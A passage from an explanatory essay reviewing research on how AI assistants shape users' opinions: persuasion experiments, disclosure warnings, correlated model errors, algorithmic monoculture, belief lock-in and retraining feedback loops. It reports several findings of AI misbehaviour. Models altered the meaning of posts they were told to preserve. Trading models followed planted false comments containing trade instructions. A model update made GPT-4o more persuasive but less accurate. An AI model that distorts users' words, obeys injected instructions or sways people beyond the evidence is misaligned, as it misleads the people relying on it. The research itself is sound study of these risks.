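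*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a different result. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

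Without a warning, the conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, which included a photograph, it lowered agreement by 0.86 points, making it 28% less persuasive. A milder version without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that models can be biased and that developers try to correct this.

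The content of the warnings probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings presented the model as an ally of the other party, which gave people a reason to defend their own side. A notice that suggestions on fracking are biased doesn't threaten anyone's loyalties in the same way. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, participants wrote and argued more after the strongest warning rather than losing interest, which supports this explanation.

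The tasks also differed. Someone in a debate can see which claims come from the chatbot and answer them, while someone writing an essay is focused on their own argument and gets suggestions as possible continuations of their own sentences. A warning can remind writers to reject a suggestion, but the shift occurred even in people who rejected all of them.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The second autocomplete experiment had 1,097 participants, or about 270 per group if it split them equally among no suggestions, biased suggestions, a warning and a later explanation. If the suggestions again shifted attitudes by about half a point, a 28% reduction, as with the strongest political warning, would be only 0.14 points. With a typical spread of about 1 point in people's answers, chance could easily produce a difference that large between two groups of this size. The experiment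 is therefore good evidence that warnings don't remove the effect, but it could have missed a modest reduction.

Disclosing a financial interest has done no better. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that the bank would earn a bonus from one of the two choices, but not which one, so they had a reason to distrust the chatbot but didn't know in which direction to correct for it. That can't fully explain the result, because Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicitly disclosing that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness. People may have learned to be wary of salespeople, as Schoar and Sun's participants were, without yet having learned to be wary of software.

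Knowing more does not reliably protect users either. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes an experiment in which 299 Republicans and Democrats used biased versions of ChatGPT, and suggests that education could help. But Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who were familiar with language models, followed politics or read a lot of news were no harder to influence. In the fund experiment, participants who invested larger amounts tended to know more about finance. Of these participants, 88% chose the better fund on their own, but fewer than half chose it when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

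Warnings can also do harm when the advice is good. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT's arguments supported the economists' consensus, so people who had read a warning were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. The strongest warning reduced the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. It also lowered participants' trust in AI chatbots generally. A warning could therefore lead people to ignore sound medical advice as well as help them resist a bank's overpriced fund.

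### From a paid session to everyday use

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers in paid online studies, and they gave the model more attention than many users would. Aldahoul and colleagues made people wait three minutes before they could answer. In everyday life, someone might skim the first paragraph of a reply and close the window. But people who ask their own questions usually want the answers, and may take them more seriously than participants who were assigned a topic.

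Survey answers are also a weak guide to behavior. The investment and donation experiments used real money, but the sums were only a few pounds. Baldinger's evidence on investors' fund purchases is more realistic, although it doesn't show what those investors believe.

Many of the models studied are old. The autocomplete studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the study of historical summaries used GPT-4o. Newer models could have stronger or weaker effects. Some decline to take sides more often, which would leave users with less of a leaning to adopt, but newer models can also be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably about the same size. OpenAI's later training apparently made the difference, and it also made the model less accurate.

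Finally, most of these studies compare AI advice with no advice, or with a conversation about something unrelated. Outside an experiment, a person without an assistant would often ask a friend, read a newspaper or use a search engine, and those sources have leanings too. Shu and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia is more informative because it measures what changes when someone replaces one source with another. People can also consult several sources. A voter who reads a chatbot's summary and then two newspapers may keep little of the chatbot's leaning, unless the newspapers lean the same way.

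## What changes when many users share a few models

Experiments on uptake measure how much one advisor influences one person. The effect on a population also depends on how many advisors people use and whether those advisors lean the same way. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these factors combine.

### A model of shared advice

A saver starts with a prior view of how much to hold in shares, consults one advisor and closes a fraction w of the gap:

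view after = (1 − w) × prior view + w × advice

advice = right answer + advisor's leaning + noise

Across many savers, the noise averages out, but the leanings shift the average view by w times the average leaning, with advisors weighted by their share of users.

Leanings in opposite directions cancel, and how much they cancel depends on two quantities. The first is the *concentration index*, H, which is the sum of the advisors' squared market shares. For three assistants with 60%, 25% and 15% of users, H is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225, or 0.445. H is 1 if everyone uses the same assistant and 0.0002 if 5,000 advisors have equal numbers of clients. The second is the correlation between leanings, r, which is 0 if knowing one advisor's leaning does not help predict another's, and 1 if they all lean the same way by the same amount.

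Suppose the leanings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. To find the variance of their weighted average, multiply every market share by every market share, including itself. All these products add up to 1, because the shares do. The products of a share with itself add up to H and count in full. The others add up to 1 − H and count only in proportion to r. The variance is therefore s² × (H + r(1 − H)), which gives the standard deviation of the error that leanings cause in the average view:

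typical error = w × s × √(r + (1 − r)H)

The table uses w = 0.3 and s = 10 percentage points. It assumes that the right answer is the same for everyone and that savers are right on average before they ask. The assumed standard deviations are 20 points for savers' prior views and 10 points for the noise.

| Advisors | r | H | Typical error in the average view (points) | Spread between savers afterwards (points) |
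|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 equal human advisors | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 14.6 |
| Three assistants (60%, 25%, 15%) | 0 | 0.445 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| The same three assistants | 0.6 | 0.445 | 2.6 | 14.4 |
| One assistant | – | 1 | 3.0 | 14.3 |

Replacing 5,000 independent advisors with three assistants makes the typical error almost 50 times as large. But this assumes the human advisors are fully independent, which is unlikely if they train at the same firms and read the same newspapers. If their leanings had a correlation of just 0.1, their typical error would be about 0.95 points instead of 0.04.

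The formula also assumes that leanings average zero. If every advisor leaned a further 5 points away from shares, the average view would fall by another 1.5 points, however many advisors there were. The Canadian advisors' shared preference for active funds shows that people have common leanings too.

The last column changes very little. Savers' views become more alike mainly because everyone moves 30% of the way toward roughly the same answer, which alone reduces the spread from 20 points to 14. Thousands of independent advisors would make users almost as similar as a single assistant would, so a researcher who finds that users have grown more alike can't conclude that they share an error.

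The typical saver is also 14.6 points from the right answer in every row. With one assistant, for example, the error in the average and the spread combine to √(3.0² + 14.3²), or 14.6. Sharing an advisor doesn't make an individual's advice any worse, but it turns errors that differ between people, and so cancel out in the average, into an error they all share.

Accommodation has the same effect as lowering w. If an assistant moved its answers halfway toward each user's prior view, it would cause only half the error in the average.

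### How similar the models' errors are

When r is above zero, there is a limit to how much adding assistants can reduce the typical error. With r at 0.6, even 100 equally popular assistants would leave a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the three in the example. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar limit applies to combining answers from equally correlated models.

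Most of the evidence on r comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would agree 33% of the time. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

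Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, however. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. Law students might well choose it too. Without a human comparison, these figures show that models share mistakes, but not that they share them more often than people do.

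Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured the correlation between models' errors, using 15 models from nine developers. On a mix of easier tests, the correlation averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. A user who switches to another company's assistant therefore gains little independence. But these correlations partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since even models developed independently would tend to miss the same hard ones.

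*Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.285, for seven models. It also calculates how many independent models would be equally useful. In the notation above, that number is 1/(r + (1 − r)H), or about 2.6 for seven equally weighted models at this correlation. The three assistants in the table are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones if r is 0 and only 1.3 if r is 0.6.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 67 models a set of math problems, and every model failed on 5.2% of them, about 2.5 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. That estimate rests on only 17 problems. The formula for the average view uses only pairwise correlations, but joint failures also matter to someone who consults several assistants hoping that at least one is right.

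The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how similarly the models lean, because each model's error on an event is its forecast minus the same outcome, scored as 0 or 1. If half the events happened and two forecasters always answered close to 50%, each varying independently by about 10 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even with no shared leaning.

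The same study has better evidence of a shared leaning. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Their average overestimate of 11 points would raise users' average forecast by about 3 points if w were 0.3.

Spiro found no clear sign of such a shift among forecasters on Metaculus, the website the questions came from. Spiro compared their forecasts just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with their first forecasts after February 1, 2023. Few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT that early, and they had little reason to defer to the models, which were far less accurate than they were.

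Similarity is harder to judge when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Pairs with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues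 tested 15 models themselves, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who made this comparison and found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

None of these studies measured leanings in ordinary advice, so the 0.6 in the table is only a plausible guess. The right value also depends on the question. Models from different companies tended to recommend Apple and Nvidia when users asked for individual stocks, but they recommended different levels of risk for the same investor.

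### A simulated market

Shared errors matter more in a market, because people's trades change the prices that others face. If a million savers with $50,000 each moved 1.5% of their money out of shares, they would sell $750 million worth. If their mistakes were scattered instead, most of the sellers would find buyers among the other savers.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models trade alike for reasons unrelated to an asset's true value. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap, then compared the behavior that this reaction didn't explain. The unexplained part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010,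 which implies an r of about 0.5.

Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests behaved more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference. The evidence for this pattern is weak because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could account for much of the trend. Lower-scoring models may also trade more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model.

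The researchers then built markets for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained copies of a single model and traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. The copies behaved alike, but they all had accurate information, so their trades corrected the price faster.

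False information reversed this result. In every round, each model read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets of models only, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders alone. Every trade the models made with neutral comments had pushed the price toward the asset's true value, but with false comments only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trades did so, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

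The size of the damage depended partly on the simulation's design. The comments contained instructions to trade on the lower estimate, and the market had no better-informed traders who could profit from correcting the price. The simulation also doesn't directly show that more capable models make markets riskier, although the paper's title suggests they do. It covered only three models, and when they had accurate information, the differences between them depended mostly on how aggressively they traded.

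Correlated behavior can come from shared information as well as shared training. Using models from several companies would not help much if they all read and believed the same false comments. Something similar happened before a Japanese election, when assistants from different companies found the Communist Party's newspaper online and recommended the party to left-wing voters.

### How a more accurate shared advisor can leave everyone worse off

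In these examples, the shared advice does harm because it is wrong in a consistent direction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an advisor can do harm even when the advisor has no such leaning and is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both firms use the algorithm and it underrates an excellent candidate, both may miss that person. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead,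 it would have another chance to notice them.

The proof requires two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either list is better on average than the one in second place on that list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that chooses second gets a better candidate, on average, if the firm that chose first used a less accurate list.

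Suppose an algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or with its own human evaluator. A firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival uses one too, because that rival will more often leave a good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore do better if they both used human evaluators than if they both used the algorithm. But if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, and both will end up worse off.

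Whether the conditions hold depends on how evaluators make mistakes. They always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, but fail in another, the Plackett–Luce model, where sharing an algorithm has no effect. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. With three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. With three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, the firms do better by sharing it.

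Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms, the best possible choice of advisors would produce at most twice the total quality that firms reach when each chooses for itself. This limit assumes that every advisor is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that leans strongly against some good candidates could break that assumption, and without it the loss has no upper limit.

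Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Careful human recruiters at all 20 firms would presumably have rejected some of these applicants too, as unqualified, so random choice is an unrealistic standard. But the result shows that firms that use different models don't necessarily make independent decisions.

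The theorem depends on rivalry, meaning that only one firm can hire a given candidate. It is therefore more relevant to people who ask the same assistant which apartment to rent or which specialist to see than to savers, who can all buy the same index fund. The first renters or patients to follow the advice may leave no apartment or appointment for the others.

### When uniform advice helps and when it harms

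Uniform advice helps most when a question has one right answer and people would otherwise make scattered mistakes. In the illustrative model, savers start with views that are typically 20 points from the right answer. A single assistant would have to lean by more than 46 points to leave the typical saver further from the right answer than they would be without advice. If savers were typically only 5 points off, a leaning of 6.5 points would be enough. The same assistant could therefore help people who know little about a subject and mislead those who know it well.

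For private decisions, a user is little affected by whether a million others received the same advice. A patient with a sprained wrist is no worse off because other patients followed the same slightly poor instructions. But shared errors do more harm than scattered ones when the outcome depends on what people do in total. For example, if an assistant wrongly sends many patients to the emergency department, those who need emergency treatment will wait longer.

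Elections are another case. Suppose 10% of voters ask an assistant how to vote, and it persuades 3% of them to switch from one party to another. The gap between those parties changes by 0.6 percentage points, which could decide a close race. If those voters had asked friends and relatives with different political views, much of their influence would have canceled out.

People's views on questions of value, unlike their answers to factual questions, are not estimates of a right answer. If users become more alike in how they weigh privacy against security, their views have not become more accurate. But less disagreement is not always a loss, because it can result from an assistant correcting facts on which the choice depends.

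Mistakes are harder to detect when everyone follows the same advice, so it helps if a few people rely on other sources, even slightly worse ones.

### Several assistants side by side

An obvious remedy is to consult several assistants at once. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) describes a feature from the AI search company Perplexity that sends a question to three models. Another model then combines their answers and points out where they agree and differ.

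Suppose every saver consulted all three assistants from the table and averaged their answers. By the formula, the typical leaning in the advice one saver received would fall from 10 points to 5.8 if r were 0, but only to 8.6 if r were 0.6. The population's average view would improve even less, with its error falling from 2.0 points to 1.7 if r were 0 and hardly at all if r were 0.6, because the three assistants' leanings were already partly canceling across users. Savers' views would also become slightly more alike, since everyone would get the same average.

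This calculation assumes that people follow a panel no more closely than a single assistant. If r is 0.6 and consulting three assistants raised w from 0.3 to 0.4, the typical error in the average view would rise from 2.6 to 3.4. The panel would give slightly better advice, but people would adopt more of the leaning its assistants share.

Users can mistake agreement between assistants for confirmation, because a unanimous answer looks the same whether or not the assistants share the same errors. Suppose three assistants each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information, and they are still right only 70% of the time.

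Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use panels of AI advisors. In their experiments, 348 participants made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the panel's advice and decided again. Participants were more accurate with three advisors than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisors agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

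The test conditions favored panels because the researchers had chosen advisors that were equally accurate but differed on individual cases. These advisors were small statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o. Commercial assistants with more similar errors would disagree less often, so users would have fewer warnings that an answer might be wrong.

Automatically combining the models' answers doesn't solve the problem. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. The seven models in *Wavering Oracles* also did worse by voting (88.6%) than the best of them did alone (95.3%). An ordinary user may not know which model is best for a given question, so a vote could still be safer than choosing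 a model at random.

Panels therefore need advisors that make different mistakes, and choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The study also tested six combinations as replacements for a single model. The combination whose errors overlapped least with the original model's improved results by 10 points, while the one whose errors overlapped most improved them by only 3. Six combinations provide only weak evidence, but the result agrees with the theory.

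*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper version, in which one screen shows several characters, such as a skeptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. Usually the same model would play all of them. On a factual question, they would probably share that model's mistakes, so r would stay close to 1 however different they sounded. The approach is more promising for questions about values, because the aim there is to show users several reasonable positions, and one model can describe positions it wouldn't recommend by default. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting alone made models' answers to open-ended requests more varied.

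Ghosh and colleagues recognize that such a panel could also manufacture a consensus. They cite an experiment in which several AI agents changed people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. A company could present four characters who seem to disagree but all lead the user to the same conclusion. There is little evidence from real users to support the proposal so far, and Ghosh and colleagues call for long-term studies comparing these panels with ordinary chatbots.

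## When models learn from the people they have influenced

Developers replace their models every few months. They train each new one partly on text that people wrote with help from earlier models, and some of the people who rate its answers use those earlier models too. A leaning can therefore pass from a model to its users and then into the next model.

Suppose the right share for a group of savers is 60% and they start there on average, but they ask an assistant that recommends 65%. With an uptake of 0.3, they move 30% of the way toward its recommendation, so their average rises to 61.5%. If the developer trains the next model entirely on what these savers now say, it will also recommend 61.5%, and neither its recommendation nor their average will change after that. The leaning has shrunk from 5 points to 1.5, but comparing the new model with its users would no longer reveal it.

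So retraining on users' views does not by itself make an error grow. An error can grow if the training data give some people too much weight, or if users and the model keep counting the same evidence as new. Researchers have formally modeled each problem.

### An AI that averages its users' beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, imagine n people who want to know one number, θ, such as the risk of a treatment. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, equal to θ plus a random error, and gets no more. The best available estimate is the plain average of all n pieces. But nobody sees them all, so people repeatedly average what they hear from one another and from an AI:

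next belief of person i = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼpⱼ + βᵢ × a

next answer of the AI = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × Σⱼ αⱼpⱼ

- pⱼ is person j's current belief, and a is the AI's current answer.
- Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i pays to person j, out of all the attention i pays to people.
- βᵢ is the weight that person i gives to the AI.
- αⱼ is the weight of person j's beliefs in the AI's training data.
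- ρ is the share of the AI's old answer that survives each update, so a low ρ means fast updating.

Everyone eventually agrees. The distance between the agreed belief and the best estimate is the *learning gap*.

The researchers then divide people into two groups, a majority and a minority, that each talk mostly among themselves. Even without an AI, the majority's evidence gets too much weight, because its members keep hearing it repeated. The table applies their formula to invented numbers. The majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group. The majority's evidence averages 100 and the minority's averages 0, so the best estimate is 66.7. Without an AI, everyone settles on 75.9. The AI's training data represent both groups in proportion to their size.

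| Weight given to the AI | Final belief, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Final belief, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% by both groups | 71.3 | 68.2 |
| 5% by the majority, 60% by the minority | 78.6 | 72.4 |

The AI's first answer is exactly right because it averages people's evidence before they have influenced one another. An AI that updates slowly stays close to that answer, but one that updates quickly soon replaces it with beliefs that the majority already dominates. If the minority relies on the fast-updating AI much more than the majority does, the result is worse than having no AI.

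Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a developer could choose training weights that reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation in a given range, however much each group relies on the AI. They prove that the answer depends on speed. When ρ is below a threshold, the set of weights that work has zero width, so a developer could not count on finding one. Above the threshold, a range of weights works.

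This is a demanding standard, and an AI that fails it may still help in a particular society, as the fast AI does in the first row of the table. But if both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always widens the gap, whatever the AI's speed. Giving the minority extra weight can help at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when segregation is low and backfires when it is high.

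The researchers also compare one global AI with local ones that specialize by topic. In this version, each group has first-hand evidence about one of two topics, and each local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic. Local AIs always improve learning compared with having no AI, but replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The proof assumes that the global AI gives each group the same weight on every topic. A real developer could get some of the same benefit from a single model by giving doctors' writing more weight on medicine and farmers' writing more weight on crops, but both approaches require knowing which group is well informed about each topic.

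The advice to update slowly comes from a model in which the AI has no leaning of its own. If the AI starts with an error, slow updating preserves that error along with good early information. In the savers' example, an assistant that kept 90% of its old recommendation at each update would leave everyone at about 64% instead of 61.5%, because savers would keep hearing the original error.

### Counting the same evidence twice

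Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such errors may persist despite a steady supply of new evidence. Their model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 users, who all estimate an unknown number μ. In every round, each agent makes a new observation equal to μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. After t rounds, an agent's own observations have an average of μ̂ and a *precision* of p = t/σ², which measures how much confidence they justify.

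A user combines this private evidence with the AI's belief from the previous round:

user's belief = (p × μ̂ + λ₂ × q × ν̂) / (p + λ₂ × q)

Here ν̂ is the AI's belief and q is the confidence it reports. The trust value λ₂ is the fraction of that confidence the user accepts, from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (accepting its reported confidence in full). The bottom line of the formula is the user's new confidence. The AI updates in the same way from all the users' beliefs, multiplying each user's confidence by λ₁.

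The mistake is that each side treats the other's belief as independent evidence. The AI's answer already contains what the user told it earlier, and the user's belief already contains the AI's previous answer. A round trip from the users to the AI and back takes two rounds and multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges to μ. If it is more than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from private observations grows only in proportion to t. New evidence soon has almost no effect on beliefs, and the group has zero probability of ever converging to the truth. Qiu and colleagues call this *lock-in*, a state in which one belief becomes dominant and persists.

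With N = 101 and both trust values at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Raising both values to 0.11 makes it 1.21. Over 100 rounds, recycled confidence then grows almost 14,000-fold, while the confidence from a person's own observations grows only 100-fold from its first-round level. So lock-in can occur even if users and the AI each discount the other's input by almost 90%.

A belief that is false in this sense can still be close to the truth. At trust values of 0.11, the update rules imply a typical final error of about 3% of σ, so if single observations are typically 10 points off, the group would settle about 0.3 points from the truth. The error is this small because the group pools many observations before its belief stops changing. With higher trust, the belief stops changing sooner and the error is larger. Lock-in would be most harmful where early evidence misled everyone in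 the same direction and better evidence arrived later.

Even a million users may not produce lock-in. The product contains N, but it also contains λ₁, the weight of a single user, which probably falls as the number of users rises. If the AI treats all its users together as one source, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), so N cancels out and the product is just λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to treat the AI as more certain than it claims to be. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about people, who may be swayed less by a poll of 5 million strangers than by a talk with five friends. They do not estimate either trust value for a real assistant.

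They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum with an "authority" that had access to the group's views. After 200 rounds, the copies had converged on positions near one end of the scale. The instructions probably contributed by describing the authority as an expert and requiring every copy to take an unambiguous stance. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients varied much less than real ones, so 100 copies of one model may agree more readily than 100 people would.

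### Trust, fact-checking and beliefs that are not numbers

Both models keep trust fixed in their main results. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in can still happen when trust varies between users and over time, as long as it changes slowly and the combined product stays above 1. But trust can collapse quickly, for example after an assistant makes a widely reported mistake. A careful person would also discover that the AI deserved less trust by comparing its past answers with their own observations, but the users in the model never do this.

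Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add fact-checking. In their model, people pass errors to one another, an AI adds its own, and developers retrain the AI on the result. Let g be the share of information that people get from the AI, and A the factor by which errors multiply when people share them. People catch a share δ of errors each round, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before anyone sees them. Errors die out if

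(1 − δ) × [A(1 − g) + g(1 − κ)] < 1

Suppose errors grow by half when people share them (A = 1.5) and 30% of information comes from the AI. If people catch 10% of errors and there is no filter, the left side is about 1.2, so errors grow. If people catch 30%, it falls to 0.95 and errors die out. Errors would also die out if people caught only 10% but a filter removed just over 80% of the AI's errors.

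If sharing does not multiply errors (A = 1), any amount of checking is enough. Errors grow because people share them, so in this model relying more on the AI makes runaway error less likely. That conclusion depends on the assumption that each new AI inherits old errors without adding any, which real models do not satisfy. Checking an assistant's answer with the same assistant would also presumably catch few errors.

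These models also make a more basic simplification by reducing what people think to one number, or to a distance from the truth. Many political questions have no true value of μ. A population can also hold the right view on average while losing minority opinions, unusual methods or local expertise. Researchers call this narrowing *knowledge collapse*. It resembles *model collapse*, in which an AI model trained repeatedly on other models' output stops producing rarer kinds of text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that AI models also make their users more uniform, and suggests that the two effects could reinforce each other. People may also contribute less new knowledge. Bos and Bosi cite a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) in which AI agents weaken collective knowledge by reducing people's effort to learn for themselves.

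### Separate audiences for separate models

In the feedback models above, everyone uses the same AI or the same pair of local ones. If liberals and conservatives choose different assistants, retraining could make the assistants diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. In that experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

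The researchers then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one copy with an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other with an audience that was 90% Republican. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies also diverged on subjects the researchers had left out of the feedback.

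Real audiences are probably less divided than 90 to 10, and the test used small models and simulated users. Some of the differences may also be due to chance in training. In a further experiment, two copies of an even smaller Qwen model disagreed on 32% of questions after learning from separate audiences and on 4% after both learned from the whole population, which gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes.

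Pooling everyone's feedback keeps models from drifting apart politically, but it also creates the single global AI that Acemoglu and colleagues warn about, whose errors reach everyone. A third possibility is that one model adapts its answers to each user's party. When Törnberg and colleagues labeled each piece of feedback with the user's party, Mistral-7B learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

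### When an AI edits what people say to each other

An AI's leaning can also spread without retraining if the AI rewrites messages between people. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts and told them to preserve the meaning, but the models still changed it. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for instance, made posts about feminism more favorable and posts about atheism less favorable. Models from different companies tended to shift posts in the same directions.

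The researchers then modeled a network in which people see one another's edited posts, adjust their opinions and post again. Let k be the weight that people keep on their original opinion, and m the weight that the author's opinion keeps in an edited post. If everyone uses the AI and people influence each other equally,

final shift in average opinion = shift from one edit × (1 − k) / (k + (1 − k)(1 − m))

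With k = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the last factor is 1.9, so an edit that moves opinions by 3 points eventually moves the population by almost 6. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. The bias being multiplied may be small, though, and the simulated users had no sources of information outside the network.

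A company can create such a bias with one line of a prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature from its published instructions and used it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the post's position more often when the post was anti-abortion. Most of this difference came from a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, and without that guideline the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

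Writing style can converge in a similar way. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes a model in which writers settle on a mixture of their preferred style and an assistant's. If the mixture is 60% the assistant's, the distance between any two writers' styles is 40% of what it would be without the assistant. Retraining the assistant on the writers' work changes the style they converge toward, but the distance stays at 40%. If each writer instead has a personal assistant that learns two-thirds from that writer and one-third from everyone, the distance is 67%. In this model, sharing an assistant makes writers more alike whether or not the assistant learns from them. The results depend on every writer being equally willing to adopt the assistant's style.

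### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It holds 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations, mostly from people who were using the site to run their own applications. They then used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Their main analysis covers the concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

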